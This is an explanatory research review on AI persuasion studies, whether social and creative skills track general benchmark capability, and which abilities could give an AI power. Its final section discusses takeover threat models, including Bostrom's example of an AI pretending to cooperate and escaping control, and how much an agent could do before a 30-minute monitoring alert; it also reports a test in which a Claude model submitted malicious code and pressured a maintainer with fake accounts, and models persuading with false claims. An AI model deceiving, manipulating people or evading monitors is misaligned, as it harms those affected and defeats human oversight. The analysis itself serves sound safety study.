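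Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68% of questions and human persuaders on 60%. Claude's lead was about 3 points when it argued for the right answer and 10 points when it argued for the wrong one. People working alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82% with Claude's help and fell to 55% when Claude misled people, compared with 78% and 62% for human persuaders. Part of the difference between helping and misleading may come from the questions, because people who already know most of the answers are easier to mislead than to help.

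The advantage also depended on the model. DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers, in which case quiz takers followed it 35% of the time, compared with 28% for human persuaders. This comparison is weaker because DeepSeek was tested in a second experiment, while the human persuaders came from the first.

Both models became less persuasive over the ten questions, while people did not. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed 60% of its later suggestions, down from 73%.

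Persuaders can therefore lose trust by deceiving, but only if the audience notices. In the policy conversations, people mostly didn't notice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied.

Liu and colleagues suggested that confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely" explained part of Claude's lead. The later experiments with experts don't support this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

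### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compared ways of making a model more persuasive. The three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. The table shows how much each change added.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, both by GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
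| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model to choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size, so the difference between them probably came from later stages of training. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. AlphaEvolve uses the same generate-and-select method to improve programs. The method made a small model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so very persuasive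 AI is not limited to companies with the largest models.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. Such a conversation would contain about 22.5 claims, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments had 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

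The false claims seem more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. But if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, as they did in the later experiments with experts, a developer who trains a model only to persuade gives it no reason to be accurate.

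### Why an earlier review found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

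The review covers studies found by May 2025, which tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of its 12 comparisons, people read a single message rather than having a conversation. A human writer can take an hour over a 200-word message, so an AI gains nothing from writing it faster. If AI's advantage comes mainly from speed and volume, it should be smallest in these single-message comparisons.

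This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the review found no significant difference between single messages and conversations in a direct comparison. With only 12 comparisons, it could easily have missed a real difference. The results also varied widely between studies, and chance accounts for only about a quarter of that variation. An average near zero can therefore hide a real advantage in some settings and a disadvantage in others.

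### Tailoring, patience and rapport

In the *Science* experiments, tailoring arguments to each person added less to AI's persuasiveness than people often expect. Giving models details such as a person's age, politics and initial opinion increased persuasion by less than one point with every method. But in any conversation, a persuader can respond to what the other person has just said. This may be one reason conversations worked better than single messages, although they also contained more information.

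AI can also keep answering questions for as long as anyone likes, but this patience didn't explain its lead over the debaters. The slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, and still did no better than they did. But conversations were limited to ten exchanges, so patience might matter more with someone who needs weeks to change their mind.

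The evidence that rapport helps persuasion is also weak. Telling models to use deep canvassing, a method based on sympathetic listening and shared stories, made them less persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant gave 407 people advice that contradicted an expert. Those who trusted the assistant more were easier to persuade, but neither tailoring nor a warm manner worked by increasing trust.

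These experiments don't rule out that rapport helps, because nearly all the conversations were between strangers who would never speak again. A friend's recommendation may be persuasive because the friend has given good advice for years, which a 14-minute conversation can't reproduce. The experiments also took place in text, and people may be more persuasive face to face, where they can use their voice and facial expressions.

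### Beliefs, costs and defences

Most of these results concern fairly loosely held opinions, such as those on zoning rules or quiz answers. The debaters had picked policy questions that they expected to argue well. There is some evidence on firmer beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. These trials provide little evidence about whether AI could change someone's religion or loyalty to a political party.

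The actions in these studies also required little sacrifice. The donations were real money, but they came from a £1 bonus that people had only just received. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested product choices with 2,012 people and found that AI models could steer shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. Choosing one product over another is still much easier than giving up savings or leaving a job.

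Labels did little to help those shoppers, but a more direct warning worked better in politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The remaining shift, about half the usual size, is still large, and nobody knows whether the warning keeps working after people have seen it many times.

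People could also defend themselves with their own AI, which could check 37 claims in seconds and point out what the persuader had left out. This would remove much of the advantage of speed. The experiments don't test this. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, and the experiments with experts disabled copying and pasting.

### Effect per conversation and reach

"Superhuman persuasion" could mean a greater effect per conversation than any person achieves, or influence over more people than any person could reach. The total effect of a campaign is roughly

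number of people reached × average effect on each

The number of conversations can vary far more than the effect of each one. An AI with an effect of about 13 points per conversation is less than twice as persuasive as a professional canvasser with an effect of 6.9 points, so a rival campaign could match it by having canvassers hold about 1.9 conversations for each of the AI's. But a canvasser can hold only about four 14-minute conversations an hour, while a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once. Even an AI that persuaded no better than a canvasser could therefore have far more influence.

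Finding people who will listen is the harder part. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent the first four weeks getting used to a new general-purpose chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

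The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. Basic income came up in conversations with just 60% of the hidden group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. If the others were unaffected, the average effect on those who saw it mentioned was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Even then, a few passing remarks had only about a sixth of the effect of the sustained argument in the open conversation.

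AI is therefore superhuman in its effect per conversation, at least in short text exchanges with strangers who have agreed to talk. It could also reach far more people than any human could, but running more copies doesn't make more people willing to listen. A company whose chatbot people already confide in every day would have less trouble finding an audience. The field experiment provides little evidence about that case, because its participants were paid to use an assistant they had known for only a few months.

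## Whether creative and social abilities are separate from general ability

Social skill and creativity are different concepts from other abilities, but it is harder to tell whether tests can measure them separately. A model that understands people well may do so because it is good at everything. Models that do well on one of the tests researchers have compared tend to do well on most of the others, but few of those tests involve social skill and almost none involve creativity.

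### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis summarises many test scores with a few weighted sums. The first sum captures the most variation between test-takers, and researchers often use it to estimate g. Each later sum captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Suppose that many models take three tests, and that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and the three tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is

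(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

because there are three variances of 1 and each of the three correlations counts twice. The first component therefore captures 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. The other two capture about 7% each.

If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component captures r + (1 − r)/k of the variance. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, this share is 25% with four tests and about 8% with twelve, so a high share is weaker evidence that the tests have something in common when there are only a few of them.

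Factor analysis, a related method, analyses only the variation that the tests share, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from principal components. With both methods, researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. It discards any dimension that is no larger than those found in random data of the same size.

### One large component in AI benchmarks

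Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors in addition to the general one but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

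The general factor is weaker in people, where mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average and g accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Part of this difference comes from measurement error, which lowers correlations. The AI tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the practical figure for human tests at about 0.75 to 0.80. Dividing each average correlation by the reliability of the tests roughly corrects for this, giving 0.75 for AI and about 0.61 for people, which shrinks the gap by nearly half. The AI tests were also less varied, and none measured spatial ability.

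Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a model in which an AI's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the underlying data captures about half the variance. The second component, which is only borderline significant, is higher for models that are good at operating computers and other multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

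Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant dimension: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu), and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer).

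| Study | Models | Tests | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting different reasoning settings separately) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Other studies have kept more factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five factors from 19 tasks, although the largest accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Zhu reports that an analysis of 29 models found three factors, and that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors depends on the tests, the models and the rule for discarding small factors.

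A dominant factor can also leave out useful information. Four benchmarks in Zhu's study imitate paid professional work, but they did not form a separate factor. Zhu predicted each of their scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small and depended on the prediction method, but it shows that one dominant factor doesn't rule out other abilities.

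### Why correlations can mislead

Newer AI models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything because they usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods. Different abilities therefore tend to improve together with release date, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age.

Suppose that two test scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Among models released on the same day, the correlation between the tests is

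(0.8 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.61

which is still high, but a good deal lower than 0.8. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will agree with almost any other benchmark covering the same years. A benchmark limited to recent models has more opportunity to disagree.

Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide, ranging from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Krakauer removed the time trend from five tests, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns instead adjusted for model size, which lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

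A substantial general component therefore remains after each adjustment, but none of the adjustments accounts for everything that could make scores rise together. For example, two companies may release models of the same size in the same week, but the richer one may have bought better training data for every subject.

### Is the general component shrinking?

Krakauer also divided models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using two mathematics tests, a knowledge test and a programming test.

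| Period | Models | Variance captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Four models are far too few to establish the fall from 92% to 64%. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer therefore treats the 64% figure as a description and doesn't claim statistical support for it.

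A better comparison adds a test of graduate-level science and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods. The first component falls from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer attributes this to specialisation, as developers began to build different kinds of models, and argues that the periods are too short for general progress to explain the fall. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and a longer period includes more general progress, which by itself raises the first component. With seven models in each group, the 15-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

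After removing the general component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and interprets this as further evidence of specialisation, with trade-offs between skills. But removing a component with nearly equal weights forces each model's remaining scores to roughly cancel out. With five tests, their average correlation must be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like, and the observed average was −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

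### Adding people to the scale

All these studies compare AI models only with one another. When researchers tried to add people to the Epoch scale, they couldn't rank people and models in a single order. Most people get nearly perfect scores on some abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so people would have to rank both above and below the same models.

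A version of the index from September 2026 therefore uses four axes. It gives each model or group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark a difficulty d and four positive weights, w₁ to w₄. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as this quantity increases:

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d

The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
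- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** difficult questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as repairing software
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests that models had mostly solved by 2024

The best models were ahead of all nine human groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had probably passed the average person but not human experts in fluid intelligence. The four-axis version was also much better than a single scale at predicting held-out scores.

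Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With data this sparse and no further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different axes. The researchers therefore added two priors, which are assumptions built into the statistical model before it is fitted to the data. The first requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The second favors placing each new AI model above its predecessor in the same family, though the data can override it. All ten runs then found the same axes, but four placed the human groups differently.

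The first prior assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. This assumption itself tends to make people's abilities rise together, which limits what the results can show about people. The difference between people and models is better supported because it appears directly in the scores. It also shows that the number of axes depends on who takes the tests, since a scale that works well for comparing models with one another can fail once people are included.

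### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component in AI benchmarks. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, each ability requires separate work, but developers work on all the abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things.

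Benchmark scores can look the same whether abilities are linked or separate. Suppose a developer's budget accounts for 73% of the variation in both mathematics and coding scores, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.73, even if improving a model's mathematics does not improve its coding.

The explanations lead to different predictions about social skill and creativity. If the deep explanation is right, a model that becomes superhuman at mathematics and science should also become much better at understanding people, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the contingent explanation, that improvement will happen only if someone provides the right training.

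Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on software agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The history of AI has examples of both patterns. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to do many tasks just by predicting text from the web.

Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations with an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen in training. If scores on it still follow general capability, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make unusual tests look less related to general capability than they are.

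Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But one part, in which a model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Weak vision could also explain the low correlation, since most of the models did better when the tests were in text.

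A stronger test would be to train a model on one skill and measure the others. If only the trained skill improves, the skills are at least partly separate, even if they correlate strongly across existing models.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Common benchmark collections include many tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, but almost none of social or creative ability. The closest to a social test in Zhu's study is τ²-Bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer solve a problem. Its results were somewhat distinct from those of the other three tests of professional work, but the estimates were imprecise, and the test also requires the model to use software tools correctly.

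This gap matters because a completely independent ability can go unnoticed in such data. Suppose ten technical tests all correlate at 0.8 and an eleventh test, of social skill, correlates with none of them. The first component then has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 out of a total of 11, or 75%, which is about the share found in studies of real models.

Parallel analysis would not detect the social ability either. A single unrelated test forms a component with a variance of 1, and the second component of random data usually has a larger variance. In Zhu's study, a second component needed a variance of more than 1.57 to count. To find a separate social ability, researchers would need several social tests that correlate with one another.

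The ADeLe Team, which develops a different way to measure AI abilities, raises another problem. Factor analysis detects only the abilities on which test-takers differ. Legs are essential for sprinting, but the number of legs would not appear as a factor in a study of Olympic sprinters, because they all have two. If every model of one generation is equally poor at inventing research projects, that ability won't appear as a factor either, even though it may be the most important difference between the models and human scientists.

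The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, designers favour tasks that distinguish between current models. The general scale therefore partly reflects which tasks helped rank the models available when people wrote the tests.

### Direct evidence on social skill

Researchers have compared a few social tests with general benchmarks. Models' scores on *EQ-Bench* (2023), a test of emotional understanding, had a correlation of 0.91 with their scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and 0.85 with ARC, a set of school science questions. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, was 0.94.

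The models ranged from small ones to the best of 2023, and such large differences in overall quality could make emotional understanding and general ability look like almost the same thing even if they are partly separate. The Chatbot Arena figure is also hard to interpret, because people may prefer a model partly for its emotional understanding.

Emotional understanding is also only one part of social skill. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did well on emotional understanding but badly on emotional conversation, so a test of conversation might not follow general ability closely even if a test of understanding does.

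*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that measures abilities without factor analysis. ADeLe rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, which include the abilities needed to answer it. A classic false-belief story might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A model's score for an ability is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. This score does not depend on which other models are tested.

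The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. One of the 18 scales covers social understanding, but none covers creativity. Most benchmarks scored 0 on the social scale. In the ADeLe Team's later summary of the data, the social demand was the highest or tied for highest in only 343 questions, about 2%. ADeLe can therefore measure social understanding separately in principle, but existing benchmarks contain few suitable questions.

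In a study of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical reasoning and social understanding both improved in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. This suggests that working out what someone believes requires some of the same reasoning as solving a logic puzzle.

Training in the other direction had less effect. In *EIBench* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to handle emotional conversations. The models became better at such conversations, but their scores in graduate-level science, programming and following instructions changed little, and their scores in competition mathematics fell slightly.

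This is better evidence of separate abilities than any correlation, because the researchers changed one skill and observed the others. If a single ability governed all of them, the other scores should have risen too. But the training may have changed how the models tend to reply more than how well they understand people. For example, a model might learn to comfort someone before giving advice without understanding them any better.

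These results suggest that social skill depends partly on general reasoning and partly on something developers can train separately. Better reasoning seems to help a model understand people, but practice with emotional conversations does little to improve its mathematics.

The evidence on creativity is weaker. In Epoch's tests of everyday research work, even the strongest models of 2026 reused existing ideas, but low creativity doesn't show that creativity varies independently of general ability. Young children, for example, write worse than they speak, yet those who speak well also tend to write well. To find out whether creativity and general ability are similarly linked in models, researchers would have to compare many models on several creative tests and see whether the generally stronger ones scored higher.

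### How people compare

In people, some social abilities are more closely related to intelligence than others. A meta-analysis by Olderbak, Semmler and Doebler (2019) found a correlation of about 0.4 between intelligence and understanding emotions, but only about 0.2 for perceiving emotions, managing them and using them in thinking.

Creativity, as psychologists usually measure it, is also weakly related to intelligence. *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (Kim, 2005) combined 21 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.17 between IQ and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. A 2021 update by Gerwig and colleagues found about 0.25. Even the higher figure means IQ accounts for only about 6% of the variation in divergent thinking (0.25² ≈ 0.06). But divergent thinking doesn't include judging which ideas are good, and that may depend more on intelligence.

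These correlations are far below the 0.85 to 0.94 that EQ-Bench found in AI models. The samples differ too much for this gap to show that social and general ability are much more closely linked in machines than in people. Most studies of people compare adults or students of similar ages. A sample of models from several generations is more like a sample of people ranging from toddlers to professors, in which arithmetic and tact would be very highly correlated.

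People and models also vary for different reasons. Two adults may differ because of their genes, health, education or personality, while two models may differ because one company bought more computing power or paid for better examples of customer service. *From Benchmarks to Skills* similarly describes its comparison with human testing as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

Models and people often have difficulty with different parts of the same test. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, people had trouble remembering which boxes they had already searched for a hidden token. Models had trouble using the search history even though they could read all of it. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty in the same conditions as people, while the other eight models agreed little with people or tended towards the opposite pattern. The result is preliminary because the human group had only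 11 people, but it is a reason not to assume that a familiar test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

We therefore can't infer from the human results how closely creativity and social skill will follow general ability in AI, but they show that an ability can be related to g and still vary a good deal independently of it. The finding that reasoning models improve at social understanding fits the human pattern, in which understanding emotions is the part of emotional intelligence most closely related to intelligence.

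Thirty models would be enough for a direct comparison. Researchers could choose models released within a few months of one another and give each several social, creative and technical tests. If the true correlation between social and technical ability were 0.3, the measured correlation would probably fall between about −0.1 and 0.6, low enough to rule out 0.8.

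## Which abilities give an AI power

An AI's social skill could improve as much as its mathematics and still add little to what the AI can bring about. Or a single missing ability could stop a system that is superhuman at everything else. Which is true depends largely on the opposition the AI faces, because power is the ability to get a result even when others try to prevent it. People who want to stop an AI can cut off its computers, change a password or refuse a request, and the AI would need a different ability to overcome each obstacle.

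### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table follows *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group as *Superintelligence 5*.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
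| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and getting others to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Social skill is one of the six listed abilities. Speed and number of copies are not on the list, although more of either would strengthen all six. Creativity matters mainly for strategy and technology research.

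Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that out-argues champion debaters in a short text chat falls far short of this standard, because the rest of civilisation includes every government, advertiser and rival AI. Whether an AI has a superpower also depends on what others can do. If every company used an equally good hacking system to find and fix flaws in its own software, no one system would have the hacking superpower, however skilled it was.

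In Bostrom's example of a takeover, researchers build an AI that gets better and better at improving itself. It eventually does most of this work, sets off an intelligence explosion and develops any superpowers it lacked. It then secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to cooperate, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

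An agent without opponents would need much less ability to gain power. Bostrom imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and unopposed. He thinks such an agent could, given time, take over much of the accessible universe with only human intelligence. Humanity is not such an agent, partly because people oppose one another.

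### Could one superpower supply the rest?

Bostrom argues that an AI with one strong skill could use it to acquire others, so he doesn't assume that it would start with all six superpowers. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. He similarly argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other forms.

AI research is the easiest of the six to convert into other abilities. *EIBench* reports that training made small models better at handling emotional conversations, and a system that could do such research unaided could train itself in a similar way. But it would need a way to measure success. Simulated people give fast feedback, but a system that learned to charm them might fail with real people, and testing it on real people would mean waiting for their replies.

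The other superpowers provide less direct routes. An AI with money or great persuasive skill could get human researchers to improve it. A skilled hacker could steal computing power, or perhaps a copy of a better model. An AI that excelled at technology research could design new equipment but would still need someone to build it. Strategizing helps an AI choose what to acquire, but it couldn't carry out its plans if it had no money, network connection or listener.

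*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system with that skill alone might not be able to do scientific research, use natural language or manipulate people. If intelligence means the ability to do nearly everything people can do, Bostrom's superpowers follow easily, but only because the definition already includes most of them.

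This objection has lost some force since 2018, because one kind of system, the language model, now writes fluently, programs and does research. But developers trained these abilities into the models, so their success is weak evidence that a system with only one of the abilities could acquire the rest by itself.

Even if an AI could turn an ability into power, doing so could take long enough for people to stop it. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars just by trading shares. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than accept this, and might make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. The second commenter is right that money is useful only while other people accept it, but may be too confident that this would work, since an AI could hide its trades behind many companies.

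Speed and stealth therefore matter more than their absence from Bostrom's list suggests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. At 100 tokens a second, one agent could write 180,000 tokens in that time, and 1,000 copies could write 180 million. Half an hour could be ample time to copy a stolen file, but it is far too little to build a factory.

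It is also uncertain whether great intelligence would be enough to overpower everyone else. Bostrom points out that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small addition to their mental abilities, so a much larger addition might bring enormous power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

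Some members of the reading group thought human power came less from intelligence than from passing on knowledge. People 20,000 years ago had no cities or machines, and changes in human intelligence since then can't explain the difference. Another member answered that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees had not. Both observations seem right. Intelligence made people adaptable, and accumulated knowledge gave them most of their present power.

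An AI trained on human writing gets much of human knowledge without rediscovering it. But it does not automatically get the factories, armies and legal rights that let people use that knowledge, and its opponents have access to the same knowledge. The comparison between humans and animals is therefore good evidence that a superintelligence could become powerful, but weaker evidence that it could defeat a whole civilisation.

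### Narrow systems are enough for a catastrophe

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks this debate distracts from a nearer danger. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, he separates the "central system" that makes decisions from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks and words. A central system with no peripheral systems can't hurt anyone. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in two years, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland.

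On this view, a human and a narrow program can together be as dangerous as a superintelligence. The human supplies the goals, social skill and access, and the program supplies the one kind of expertise the human lacks. Sotos is most concerned about biotechnology, where specialised software could give many more people abilities that only experts have now. He argues that such software must exist before a superintelligence does, since a superintelligence has to excel at biology too. But the software could arrive as part of a general system, in which case both dangers would arrive together.

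Sotos supports the argument with a formula. Suppose that N people or machines are able to end civilisation, and that each has an independent probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

years. With 3,000 people and a probability of one in a million each, this is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

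These reductions are small because the superintelligence is assumed to be no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and says that it would add as much risk as 50,000 more people with the ability. He expects those people to exist sooner than the machine. But his formula shows that such a machine could matter a great deal:

| People already able to end civilisation | Median without the machine | Median with the machine |
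|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |

The larger group is Sotos's count of people who wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Writing such papers doesn't prove that someone could end civilisation, so the true number could be far smaller. The superintelligence is unimportant only if very many people already have that ability. The formula also assumes that everyone acts independently, but a superintelligence might deceive or recruit some of these people.

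Sotos's argument is stronger about destruction than about power. A narrow system could help someone kill millions of people, but it could not defend itself, repair its power stations or govern the survivors. An AI would need much more breadth to take control and keep it. Many defences would help against both mass killing and takeover, though. Even a brilliant plan may need equipment that doesn't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every 1,000 feet around the world, and the time needed to build it gives people a chance to respond.

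### The weakest ability

When a plan has several stages, the weakest ability can matter most. Suppose that an AI has to find a flaw in a company's software, write a program that exploits it, and persuade an employee to install the program. If these stages succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072

or about 7%. Raising the last probability to 0.5 increases the total to 36%. Making the AI perfect at both technical stages would increase it only to 10%.

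The same pattern holds for small improvements. If the whole plan succeeds with probability T and one stage succeeds with probability p, raising p by a small amount d raises T by d × T/p. Here, one more percentage point of success at persuasion adds 0.72 points to T, while one more point at finding flaws adds 0.08.

People are an obstacle in real software projects too. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

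If a system's skills are uneven, a modest gain in its weakest skill could therefore increase its power more than a large gain in its strongest. But this calculation depends on two assumptions.

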